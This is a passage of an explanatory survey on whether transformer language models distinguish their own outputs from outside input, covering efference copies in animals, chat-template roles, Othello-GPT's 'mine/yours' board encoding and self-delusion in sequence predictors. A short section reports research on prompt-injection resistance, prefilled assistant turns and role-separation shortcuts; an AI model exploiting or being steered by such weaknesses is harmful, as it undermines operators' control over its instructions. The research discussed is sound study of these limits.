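# Self/world representations in transformer models: which mechanisms exist and which are missing

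## What a self/world distinction is and which parts of a transformer could carry it

A self/world distinction is a system's ability to treat what it produces differently from what comes from outside. Animals need one because their own movements stimulate the same sense organs as events around them do. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, have a similar problem. A chatbot's input mixes its own earlier replies with users' messages, documents and tool output, all in the same format, a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Nearly all language models are transformers, and an ordinary transformer has no special part for telling its own words from anyone else's. Several of its general-purpose parts could make the distinction, but whether they do depends on training.

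The capacity is functional, and experimenters can measure it by comparing how a system handles the two kinds of signal. Whether the system has experiences is a separate question, which *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves aside because there is no accepted third-person test for it.

### The efference copy and the comparator

The standard biological account dates to 1950, when Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt in Germany and Roger Sperry in the United States independently proposed that the brain uses an internal copy of its own motor commands to interpret sensory input. *A History of Corollary Discharge* (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020) describes the German experiment. A fly at rest turns to follow a moving scene, a reflex that steadies its view. When the fly moves on its own, the scene also sweeps across its eyes, but the reflex does not fire.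 To test whether movement simply switches the reflex off, von Holst and Mittelstaedt rotated a fly's head by 180 degrees, which reversed the apparent motion of the scene. Once the fly started moving, it circled without stopping. If movement switched the reflex off, the reversal should have made no difference. They concluded that the motor centre sends the sensory centre a signal that cancels the visual motion the fly's own movement should cause, and that when the head was rotated, this signal added to the motion instead.

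The internal copy is called the efference copy. Sperry called it corollary discharge, and many authors use the two terms interchangeably. *A primer on corollary discharges* (Whitford and Ford, 2026) points out that the signal is often not a literal copy, since it can leave the motor system at several levels and reach several levels of sensory processing.

The wiring is clearest in singing crickets. A male cricket sings by rubbing its forewings together, at over 100 decibels at the source, and its ears are on its front legs. James Poulet and Berthold Hedwig recorded from the auditory neurons of singing crickets and, as Fukutomi and Carlson recount, found that these neurons fired fewer spikes in response to the cricket's own song than to 100-decibel pulses at rest. When they removed one forewing, so that the cricket made the singing movements silently, the auditory neurons were still inhibited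 in time with the wings. The inhibition also stayed in time with the motor signal after they cut the nerves that could have carried feedback from the moving body. They traced the inhibition to an identified interneuron. Activating that cell suppressed the auditory neurons, and inactivating it during song removed the inhibition.

A comparator tests an input against what the system expected or intended to produce, whereas this circuit can work without checking whether the sound that arrives is the sound the wings should have made. *Temporal adaptation of sensory attenuation for self-touch* describes the standard model for human movement, in which the brain sends a movement plan to the muscles and a copy of it to a forward model, which predicts the resulting sensation. When the movement is over, the brain compares the prediction with the sensation and weakens the sensation if they match. Whitford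 and Ford describe some evidence for this from speech studies, in which researchers record people's brain activity as they repeat a syllable such as "ah". The auditory cortex responds less to the speaker's undistorted voice than to a recording of it played back later, and the reduction disappears when the experimenters distort the voice as the person speaks. So the signal behind the reduction seems to carry information about how the voice should sound as well as the fact that the person is speaking.

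A comparator can also be learned. African mormyrid fish emit electric pulses, and each pulse sets off a long, complicated response in the fish's own electroreceptors. The neuroscientist Curtis Bell worked with a paralysed fish that issued the command for a pulse without producing one, and delivered an artificial pulse after each command. Neurons in the fish's brain responded strongly at first, but much less after several minutes of pairing. When Bell then stopped the artificial pulses, the neurons responded to the command alone with an inverted version of their original response, because the fish had learned to subtract that response.

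A familiar human example of the self/world distinction is that people can't tickle themselves, though the evidence for this is more mixed than its fame suggests. Kilteni (2025), in *The extraordinary enigma of ordinary tickle behavior*, cites a 1971 experiment in which adults found strokes on their soles more ticklish when another person made them, and a later sample in which 315 of 322 people felt self-generated touch as weaker than external touch. Knoetsch and Zimmermann (2021), in *The spatial specificity of sensory attenuation for self-touch*, observe that foreknowledge cannot be the whole reason, because a touch from someone else still tickles when one sees it coming. According to *Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch*, a delay of only 100 milliseconds between movement and touch weakens the effect and leads people to attribute the touch to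 an outside cause.

These findings fit a comparator. It is well established that the source of a touch matters, but less well established that a comparator explains the whole effect. The brain-imaging studies used taps or light strokes on the palm, and Kilteni notes that nobody has yet imaged the mechanism with the kind of touch that makes people laugh. Self-touch also tends not to feel ticklish at all, whereas simple attenuation would predict a weaker tickle. And in *The human tickle response and mechanisms of self-tickle suppression*, touching oneself reduced the ticklishness of another person's simultaneous tickling, which looks more like general inhibition than a precise match between prediction and sensation.

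### Three capacities under one name

The simplest kind of self/world distinction is marking. A system marks its own signals if its internal processing differs depending on whether it produced them, as the cricket's does. In a language model, the counterpart would be a difference between the internal vectors for the model's own message and those for the same text from somebody else. Li and colleagues call this difference a self-index.

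A second capacity is distinguishing one's own actions from observations when drawing inferences. A falling barometer is evidence of rain, but if someone pushes the needle down by hand, its position is no longer evidence about the weather because it no longer depends on air pressure. Causal theorists call such a push an intervention and write it do(a). An agent's own acts are interventions in this sense. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) considers a model that imitates an expert without knowing some fact θ that guided the expert's choices. If the expert had chosen action *a*, the choice would be evidence about θ, and the right belief would be P(θ | a). When the model itself chooses *a* without knowing θ, the choice is not evidence about θ, and the right belief is P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ). The model can learn about θ only from the consequences of its action. The paper compares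 this distinction to the efference copy, which keeps an animal's sensory system from mistaking the animal's own actions for something the environment did.

A self-model is more demanding. It is a representation of the system's own states, outputs or role that the system uses in later processing. A record that the system never uses is not a model in any useful sense. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes a strict version, called self-monitoring, in which the system uses a representation of its own prior state to evaluate a public consequence of that state and then to guide what it does next.

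Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose that a network contains a world model, a representation of the state of the outside situation, when some simple function maps its internal state to that outside state. They call the model "learned" only if no equally simple function could recover that outside state directly from the input. The same test applies to self-models. If the input already labels who wrote each message, finding the author's role inside the network may show only that the network kept that label.

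A system can have one of these capacities without the others. The cricket marks its song using a circuit that contains no model of the cricket itself. Ortega and colleagues note that in control engineering and reinforcement learning (training by reward), the agent is usually outside the probabilistic model, and its actions only select which distribution applies. Such a program draws correct inferences from its acts without a self-model or any mark on its signals. Conversely, a chatbot could mark every sentence it has written and still treat its own guesses as evidence that they are true.

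### How a transformer produces text

A transformer starts with a lookup table that holds one vector, the token embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. A token gets the same embedding wherever it occurs. The embeddings then pass through a series of blocks, each with an attention layer and a feedforward layer (also called an MLP). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the model as a set of channels, one for each token position. Each channel is a running vector, the residual stream, which begins as the token's embedding. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it, so at any depth the residual stream equals the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it.

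Feedforward layers work on one position at a time. Attention layers alone move information between positions. An attention layer has several heads working in parallel, and each head computes, for position *i*,

$$\text{out}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position *j*, and $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position *i* gives to position *j*. The head computes these weights by comparing a "query" vector from position *i* with a "key" vector from each position *j*, then normalising the results so that the weights add up to one. $W_V$ determines what the head carries over from position *j* (the "value"), and $W_O$ determines how the head writes it at position *i*. The restriction to *j* ≤ *i* is the causal mask, which lets a position draw only on itself and earlier positions.

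Because of the causal mask, new text never alters the states of earlier positions, so software can store each position's keys and values once, in the key-value cache, and reuse them at every later step. The cache is the closest thing a transformer has to a running memory of its own processing, and it holds far more than the text alone.

After the last block, an unembedding matrix turns the residual stream at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A sampling routine outside the network draws one token from them. The software appends the token to the text, the network processes the new position, and the cycle repeats.

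Pretraining sets a network's weights by having it predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. The base model has no role of its own. It continues whatever document it is given, and the text it learned from existed before it wrote anything. Post-training, by examples, preferences or reinforcement learning, turns the base model into an assistant. This stage introduces a chat template, a fixed format that labels each message as system (the operator's standing instructions), user, assistant or tool. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2025) describes the format of the Llama 3 models. A marker opens the text. Each message then has a header (a start marker, the role word and an end marker), followed by the content and a marker that closes the turn. To request a reply, the software adds an assistant header with nothing after it and lets the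 model continue.

### One sentence in two turns

Take the sentence "The bridge is closed today" and put it in a user turn, then in an assistant turn, with everything else the same. In a template like Llama 3's, the two inputs differ only in the header's role word. (Some templates also add formatting to assistant messages, which experimenters have to control for.)

The lookup table returns the same vector for "bridge" in both cases, because it knows nothing about headers. Any difference must therefore arrive through attention. In block 1, a head at the position of "bridge" takes a weighted sum over the earlier positions, and the header's role word is one of them. Leaving aside the normalisation step before each layer, what the role word *r* contributes to that sum is

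$$A_{ir}\, W_O W_V\, x_{\text{user}} \quad\text{or}\quad A_{ir}\, W_O W_V\, x_{\text{assistant}}$$

and a change in the weight on the role word also shifts the weights on all the other positions, since they must still add up to one. If the head gives the role word no weight, or if its matrices map both words to the same vector, the header leaves no trace through that head. Block 2 can then amplify whatever difference block 1 produced, pass it along to further positions, or erase it. The architecture provides the path and the learned weights decide what travels on it.

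Li and colleagues observed this in Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight chat model. They placed the same texts in assistant, user and system messages and divided the distance between the user and system versions by the average distance from the assistant version to the other two. A ratio of 1 means that the assistant version is no more distant than the others, and a low ratio means that it stands apart. The ratio was 0.98 for the embeddings of the three role words and 0.26 for the message text after one block. So the embedding of "assistant" is not set apart from those of the other role words, but assistant text is already distinct after the first block, where attention first acts.

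The cricket's efference copy comes from the command that moves its wings, whereas the "assistant" header comes from the software around the model. That software can put the header above any text, including a prefill (words that someone else has put in the assistant's turn), so a model that relies on the header can wrongly treat those words as its own output.

### What is left of an intention after sampling

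A transformer does have something closer to an efference copy. Suppose a chat model is about to refuse a request. At the latest position *t*, before the model has produced any of the refusal, the residual stream already makes tokens that begin a refusal more likely. This state is an intention in a purely functional sense. The sampling routine then draws a token, say "I", and processing moves to position *t*+1.

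At the new position, attention in block *l* reads what block *l*−1 produced at earlier positions, and attention in block 1 reads the embeddings. Most of the state at *t* therefore remains available through the cache. The exception is the output of the last block, *L*, which no later attention layer reads and which influences the future only through the sampled token. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) identified this as a general restriction of the design, in which a layer can use only lower-level representations of the past even though the network has already computed the higher-level ones.

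A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits, so it loses information from the final residual stream, which is a vector of thousands of numbers. *What do your logits know?* (2026) points out that this vector contains information beyond the next-token prediction. But the final state is the output of block *L*−1 plus what block *L* adds, so only that last addition is unavailable to later positions. Depth is the tighter constraint. In a network of 64 blocks, a plan that forms in block 5 is available to 59 blocks at every later position, while one that first appears in block 60 is available to only four.

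Standard transformer components could therefore implement a comparator. At position *t*+1, the network has the embedding of the token that actually appeared, and attention can retrieve the state at position *t* that favoured some tokens over others. The network could use a mismatch between the two to classify the token as not its own. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) presents evidence that some Claude models use such earlier states when judging whether a reply was intended.

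But the design limits what any comparator of this kind can detect. Sampling happens outside the network, and the internal states depend only on the weights and the tokens in context. The same tokens under the same headers therefore produce the same vectors (rounding aside), whether the model sampled them or a person typed them. The network can estimate how likely it was to write a sentence, but it has no record of having written it. At best, it can infer authorship by comparing that probability with the chance that somebody else would have written the same words, and a prefill that closely matches what the model would have written gives no sign of its origin.

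### What probes and edits can show

Researchers look for these routes in a trained model with probes, which are small classifiers, usually linear, trained to read a property from the model's internal vectors. If a probe can tell assistant text from user text at block 20, the information is present there in an accessible form, but the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, urges care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information alone. Amnesic probing tests whether the model uses the information by removing what a probe has found and measuring whether the model's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites the finding from this method that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the information matters to the task.

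Probes for self and world deserve extra suspicion because the header in the input already names the role. A probe may score well only because the model's activations retain information from that header.

An edit of activations tests use directly. The experimenter changes the internal vectors while the model runs and watches what it does. One version swaps a few coordinates between two runs. Let *x* be the state of a sentence in the assistant turn, *y* the state of the same sentence at the same position and block in a user turn, and let the columns of *B* be a few perpendicular directions of unit length along which the two tend to differ. The edit

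$$x \leftarrow x + (y - x)\,BB^{\top}$$

gives the assistant version the user version's values along those directions and leaves the rest alone. If the model then stops treating the sentence as its own, those coordinates mattered to the behaviour. The reverse swap tests whether they are enough to create the behaviour in a user message. In concept injection, a related technique, the experimenter adds a vector that stands for some concept, such as bread, and checks whether the model's answers reflect it.

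Edits need controls to check that they haven't simply damaged the model. An edit of the same size along random directions should have little effect, and unrelated abilities such as arithmetic should survive. Even a clean result applies only to the model and task tested. If an edit has no effect, the function may well depend on directions that the experiment didn't change.

Researchers who want to show that a model monitors itself must also rule out inference from its own output. A model can read its earlier words, notice that they look odd and infer that something is wrong, as an outside reader would. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) does not count this as introspection, and evaluates only the first token of the model's answer, when the model has no earlier text of that answer to read.

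### Three meanings of "transformers lack it"

Sometimes the claim is that the architecture has no dedicated component, such as a connection from output to input other than the sampled token, a built-in comparator, or a tag marking each token's source. This is true of the ordinary transformer, as its design shows. But we can infer little from it about what a trained model can do, because training can produce mechanisms that no one designed. For example, Elhage and colleagues found that small transformers develop induction heads, which are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. These heads form during training from the same general-purpose parts that the model uses for everything else.

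More often the claim is, or should be, that the parts could carry the distinction but have not been trained to. Evidence for this has to come from the behaviour of trained models, or from probing and editing them, and it holds only for the models tested. Wang and colleagues found a case where a mechanism was available but went unused. They fine-tuned a Llama 3 model to treat system text as instructions and user text as data, and it became much better at resisting users who tried to take control. But when they swapped the contents of the two roles, its answers changed little, as they would not have if the model had relied on the role header. It had learned to follow certain kinds of task, whichever role they came from. After they trained away that shortcut, they found that the model also tended to treat the text nearest the start as the instruction. In one test, putting a few harmless sentences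 before the real instruction cut its success rate from 100% to below 50%, even though every prompt contained the correct header.

Comparing models with the same architecture separates the effects of training from those of architecture more clearly. Qwen3.8-27B internally distinguishes its own messages from other messages. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B share its architecture but do not make this distinction by Li and colleagues' measure.

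The strongest claim is inability in principle, meaning that no setting of the weights would produce the capacity. Failed models cannot establish this, since the next one might succeed, and a single model that has the capacity refutes it. Establishing it requires an argument about information flow. For example, no amount of training will let an ordinary transformer tell a typed sentence from a sampled one when the tokens and headers are the same, unless further information reaches it through another channel. The argument from missing recurrence is that a network without internal loops cannot keep a model of itself, which is a much broader claim of inability in principle. Chalmers (2023), in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, thought it plausible that transformers can in principle have robust world models. He took the open question about both world models and self-models to be whether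 current systems already contain them, which only experiments on those systems can answer.

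## A board-game transformer that represents the board as "mine" and "yours"

Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello, is the best-known example of a transformer that learned to track an external situation without a component built for that purpose. It tracks the board from the perspective of the player about to move, representing each disc as that player's or the opponent's.

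Othello starts with four discs in the centre of an 8×8 board. Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Since one move can change discs several squares away, a list of moves does not directly show which player owns each disc.

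Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer only on such lists. It had eight layers, eight attention heads per layer and a residual stream of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square outside the centre. A token such as C5 identifies the square but not the player or the colour. The network was trained solely to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. It was not given the rules, a picture of the board or even the information that C4 is next to B4. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because a second network, trained without any games that opened with C5 (one of the four possible first moves), had an error rate of only 0.02%.

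### Reading and editing the board

To find out whether the network kept track of the board, the researchers trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The lowest error rate for linear probes was 20.4%, not far below the roughly 27% they scored on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7% at the network's seventh layer, compared with about 26% on the random network.

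*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, raises the possibility that the probe, not the model, worked out the board, since a nonlinear probe can do some computing of its own. The probe's failure on the random network is evidence against this, and an editing experiment is stronger evidence. In each of 1,000 test positions, Li and colleagues adjusted the network's activations until the probe reported a different state for one square, then compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, from 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so the network was not simply recalling positions from training.

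### Why the linear probes failed

Nanda gave the first explanation in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (2023), which describes a weekend project. One neuron seemed to detect a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on every other move, and the same pattern with the colours swapped on the moves in between. This makes sense if the network encodes discs as "mine" or "yours", where "mine" means belonging to the player who moves next.

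A short game shows the difference between the two ways of labelling. Black opens at C5, white replies at C6, black plays D6 and white plays E6.

| After move | Next to play | Disc on C5 | Disc on D5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Black C5 | White | black, "yours" | black, "yours" |
| 2. White C6 | Black | black, "mine" | white, "yours" |
| 3. Black D6 | White | black, "yours" | black, "yours" |
| 4. White E6 | Black | black, "mine" | black, "mine" |

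The disc on C5 stays black throughout, but its label changes every turn because the player to move changes. The disc on D5 starts white, and each of the first three moves captures it. Each capture changes the disc's colour just as the turn passes to the other player, so the two changes cancel out and the label stays "yours". Move 4 does not capture the disc, so its label changes to "mine".

A linear probe cannot recover a disc's colour from this encoding. Let *s* be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let *p* be +1 when black is next to play and −1 when white is. A disc is black exactly when *sp* = +1. A linear probe that reads these two features computes *as* + *bp* + *c*, which must be positive for (*s*, *p*) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and negative for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Adding the first two cases gives 2*c* > 0, and adding the last two gives 2*c* < 0, so no choice of weights works. A probe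 with a hidden layer can compute the product *sp*, and Nanda suspects that the original nonlinear probes did this.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested the idea systematically on the same network. Linear probes reached at most 75% accuracy with the labels "black", "white" and "empty", but 99.6% with "mine", "yours" and "empty". The researchers could also change a disc's owner more simply, by adding the probe's "mine" or "yours" vector for that square to the residual stream. This cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10 and worked about as well as the earlier, more elaborate method.

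The "mine" and "yours" perspective probably comes from attention heads in the first layer, some of which attend only to the moves of the player about to play and others only to the opponent's. Because the players usually alternate, a head can do this by attending to every second position.

Later work suggests that the result holds in other networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also changed the predicted moves by editing a linear representation of the board, and found that the network seems to develop and use this representation about halfway through its layers. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and concluded that they all learn the board layout. In *MetaOthello* (2026), linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" also worked, though somewhat less accurately,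 in networks trained on several variants of the rules at once.

The network represented the board linearly, but the first linear probes missed this because they used the labels that seemed natural to people. Probes for self-representations could fail for the same reason, so a negative result alone does not show that a representation is absent.

### Who "mine" refers to

Othello-GPT shows that a world model organised around a point of view can arise from ordinary attention and feedforward layers. This point of view helps with the task because swapping the colour of every disc turns black's legal moves into white's, so a network that represents discs as "mine" and "yours" can use the same machinery for both players. But Nanda estimates that the board takes up 128 of the residual stream's 512 dimensions, two per square, and expects language models to build such representations only where they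 improve prediction enough to justify the capacity they use.

"Mine" means belonging to the player whose move the network is predicting, not to the network itself. In training, the network predicted moves for black and white in turn, and it had produced none of the moves in its input.

Suppose Othello-GPT plays white against a person. Its moves and the person's enter the input as the same kind of token, and the "mine" and "yours" labels depend only on whose turn it is. If the two swapped sides and played the same sequence of moves, every internal vector would be the same. If the network played both sides, it would encode each disc it had just placed as "yours", because the other colour moves next. It therefore lacks even marking, the simplest kind of self/world distinction. A chat model could have the same limitation. An internal direction for "text by the current speaker" would help predict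 any dialogue, including one between two strangers, so finding it would not show that the model recognises its own text.

### Is the learned board coherent?

One objection is that a network can predict legal moves, and even pass a probe test, while its model of the world is incoherent. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the point about legal moves with a version of Connect-4 in which players keep dropping discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

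They propose two stricter tests based on longer continuations. The compression test checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two move sequences that lead to the same position. The distinction test checks whether, when two sequences lead to different positions, the model picks out continuations that are legal in one but not the other.

Transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan did poorly on these tests. Nearly all of their predicted turns were legal, and probes recovered the current intersection more than 90% of the time. Yet the best model, trained on random walks, scored only 0.50 for compression, and the street map the researchers reconstructed from its routes contained impossible streets and flyovers. A model trained on shortest routes completed 99% of its trips correctly, but only 8% when the researchers gave each turn a 10% chance of a forced detour.

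Vafa and colleagues then tested two versions of Othello-GPT from the original 2022 study. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression. When each of its moves had a 10% chance of being swapped for another legal one, it finished only 5% of games without an illegal move. The version trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 on both measures of distinction, and it finished 97% of games legally under the same disruption.

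So the objection holds for the championship network but not for the one trained on random games, where Nanda and colleagues found the mine/yours encoding. Random play probably helps because it reaches the same positions by many routes. But the random dataset was also more than a hundred times larger, so variety may not be the whole reason. Either way, the result is a reason for caution about chat models, because their training text is more like championship games than random ones. People wrote it for a purpose, and it covers only a small part of what they could have written.

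### Klein's argument from format

Klein (2025) raises a more general objection about what transformers can represent. *What do Language Models Model?* argues that language models model their corpus rather than the human capacities that produced it. The argument depends on format, meaning the structure of a representation as opposed to its content. A set has no order, a list has a linear order, and a graph or an array has more structure than a list. Klein holds that human language processing needs this richer, "supralinear" structure and that transformers support linear formats at best.

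His main evidence is a consequence of the causal mask that he calls substring invariance. "Fish" is a verb in "To fish, you need a rod" and a noun in "To fish, you are a giant". A person can revise their reading of "fish" after seeing the rest of the sentence, but a transformer cannot change the vectors it has already computed for the word.

Klein concedes that transformers could get around this if each later position carried the entire structure up to that point, though he sees no obvious mechanism for it. Othello-GPT does something very close to this. At every move, the residual stream at a single position holds the state of all 64 squares, and editing that state changes the prediction. The network computes a new board at each position and never goes back to revise its record of an earlier one.

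This weakens the step from substring invariance to linear format, but it doesn't refute Klein's view. He distinguishes containing information about a structure from having a format with that structure, and 64 separately readable labels might be more like a list than a grid. The knowledge of which squares form a line could be in the weights. Klein also suggests that transformers compute, in a few parallel steps, the states that a step-by-step machine would pass through while producing the corpus. This fits Othello-GPT rather well. In Othello those states are the successive boards, so a good model of the corpus is also a model of the world behind it. Everyday text isn't produced by such a machine, so a good model of that text might not be a model of the world.

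### When a representation counts as a world model

Li and colleagues' 2025 definition doesn't count a world model as learned if it is already evident from the input, and Othello shows why. A square stays occupied once someone has played there, so whether it is empty is a linear function of the move list. A probe that finds the empty squares is therefore weak evidence of a learned world model. Who owns a disc is harder to work out. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing every probe score with a floor, the score that simple inputs already achieve, and a ceiling, the score that the full input allows. A score at or below the floor does not show that the network has worked anything out.

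Under the 2025 definition, a world model must also be causal, meaning that the network's output depends on it. The edits show that Othello-GPT's board representation is causal, but it doesn't fully explain the network's moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the network often computes the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than it computes the full board. They suspect that it uses shortcuts late in the game, when more of the remaining squares are legal, although editing the board representation still changes its predictions at that stage. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) similarly found that other board-game models' predicted moves matched the true board less closely than the probes' readings did.

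Some definitions of a world model require it to represent more than the current state. *Beyond World Models* (2025) includes the rules by which states change, and questions whether even that would amount to human-like understanding. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) credits Othello-GPT with an internal model of the rules as well as the board. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) looked for the rules directly. Their linear probes separated legal moves from illegal ones and distinguished three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, trapping no discs, and making a move legal only for the opponent. This is evidence that the network's activations carry information about the rules, including whose turn it is, but the researchers have not yet tested whether the network uses that information.

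The strictest of these definitions, in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), requires a compressed model of real-world sensory observations together with an agent's actions. Othello-GPT meets neither requirement, because it has no senses and trained entirely on moves it did not make.

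## A predictor that mistakes its own actions for evidence

Like Othello-GPT, language models are first trained to predict sequences they did not produce, in this case text written by people. Developers then use them to write new text. People usually have reasons for what they do and write, so a good predictor learns to infer hidden facts from their choices. When the model makes a choice itself without access to those facts, it can then treat its own choice as evidence of them and become confident in what was only a guess. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. More data and larger models don't remove it, because the inference is correct for the people in the data and wrong only for the model's own actions.

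### The prize and the frog

Their smallest example has two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog, with each arrangement equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. Let θ be the prize's location and *a* the box opened. A model has learned the correct probabilities for all of this, but it cannot observe θ.

Suppose the model watches the expert open box 1. Bayes' rule gives

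$$P(\theta=1 \mid a=1) = \frac{P(\theta=1)\,P(a=1\mid\theta=1)}{\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,P(a=1\mid\theta)} = \frac{\tfrac12\cdot 1}{\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot 0} = 1$$

The model predicts a prize with certainty, and it is right, because the expert knew.

Now the model chooses a box instead of the expert. It has no information about θ, so it gives each box a probability of 1/2 and picks one at random, say box 1. If it treats this choice as evidence about θ, as it did the expert's, the same calculation again gives a probability of 1 that the box holds a prize. It would get the same result if it had picked box 2, but half the time the box it picks will hold a frog.

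The mistake is in the factor P(*a* | θ), which describes how the expert chooses. The model chose by some other rule Q(*a*), which is the same wherever the prize is. Treating the choice as an intervention means using that rule instead:

$$P(\theta=1 \mid do(a=1)) = \frac{\tfrac12\,Q(a=1)}{\tfrac12\,Q(a=1)+\tfrac12\,Q(a=1)} = \frac12$$

The probability of a prize follows by averaging over the two locations:

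$$P(\text{prize} \mid do(a=1)) = 1\cdot\tfrac12 + 0\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac12$$

The calculation leaves out the factor that normally links the action to its causes, as it would for the barometer needle that someone pushes by hand. Ortega and colleagues compare this step to the efference copy.

Leaving out the right factor requires knowing what causes what. If someone waited for the model to choose a box and then put the prize in it, the choice would determine the prize's location, and the model would be right to be certain of it. The probability of each combination of chosen box and prize location could be the same in both cases, so these probabilities alone can't determine which calculation to use.

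### A failed pull that raises confidence

The error can compound in a longer task, such as a bandit problem, where a player repeatedly chooses among several arms, like the levers of slot machines, that pay out at different rates. Ortega and colleagues use five arms. The best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25% each. The expert knows which arm is best but pulls it only 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%.

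Suppose a model imitating this expert pulls arm 3 and gets no reward.

| | If arm 3 is best | If one particular other arm is best |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that the expert would pull arm 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Chance of no reward from arm 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Product of all three (conditioning) | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| Product without the expert's choice (intervening) | 0.05 | 0.15 |

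Four other arms could be best, so conditioning puts the probability that arm 3 is best at 0.03 / (0.03 + 4 × 0.015) = 0.33. Intervening gives 0.05 / (0.05 + 4 × 0.15) = 0.08. The failure should have lowered the model's initial probability of 0.2, but conditioning raises it.

The expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 if arm 3 is best than if another arm is, and that pull is a third as likely to fail. If the model conditions on its own pulls as evidence, each failure on arm 3 therefore doubles the odds of arm 3 being best against any other arm. After five failures in a row, the model would give arm 3 a probability of 0.89. If it treated its pulls as interventions, the probability would be 0.001.

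The paper prints three sample runs of twenty rounds for each method, with arm 1 as the best arm. One of the conditioning runs pulled arm 3 in every round from the third on, although only four of those 18 pulls gave a reward. Another mostly pulled arm 2, and the third found arm 1. All three intervening runs found arm 1, and they pulled it in 14 of their combined last 15 rounds. The runs don't quite fit the stated set-up, so they are better read as an illustration than as a measurement. Even a model certain that arm 3 is best should copy the expert and pull it only 60% of the time, so 18 pulls in a row would happen about once in 10,000 times.

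In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) ran a similar bandit for 2,000 steps and averaged the results over 100 trials. The learner that treated its actions as interventions matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. The learner that conditioned on them as evidence succeeded at some settings and failed at others, with a sharp boundary between the two. It did better when the expert made more mistakes, which makes sense because an erratic expert's choices are weaker evidence. Where it failed, it picked an arm at random and repeated it indefinitely, so it was right in only one episode in five. The researchers call this "latching" and note that engineers had already seen it in self-driving systems that learned from human drivers and kept repeating their last steering or braking action.

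### One symbol for *x* and do(*x*)

These bandit learners can intervene because the researchers wrote θ and the expert's rule into them. A sequence predictor has neither, and its input does not show which symbols it produced itself. Ortega and colleagues suggest thinking of *x* and do(*x*) as two different symbols. With binary symbols, there are 2³ = 8 possible histories of length three. If each symbol can be observed or self-produced, there are 4³ = 64, and the model must learn the right prediction for each.

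For language models, the hidden cause is whatever the writer knew. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In its training data, people who named an author had usually looked at the paper. So when the model reads its own guess, it takes it as evidence that Maxwell is the author and elaborates on the mistake. Ortega and colleagues add that if the next model is trained on such text, the training will only confirm the delusion.

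### Factual and counterfactual teaching

One proposed remedy is to train the model on histories that contain its own actions. At the start of each training episode, the trainers draw a value of θ and show it to an expert but not to the model.

When the next event is an observation, the model predicts it and then receives a penalty of −log P(*o*), where *o* is the actual outcome. The penalty is large if the model gave *o* a low probability. This is called factual teaching, and it is how language models normally train.

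When the next event is an action, the model assigns a probability to each option, samples one, and adds it to the history. The expert then states what they would have done at that point, and the model receives a penalty based on the probability it gave to the expert's action. The expert's action does not enter the history, and the episode continues from the model's own. Ortega and colleagues call this counterfactual teaching because the penalty depends on an action that nobody took.

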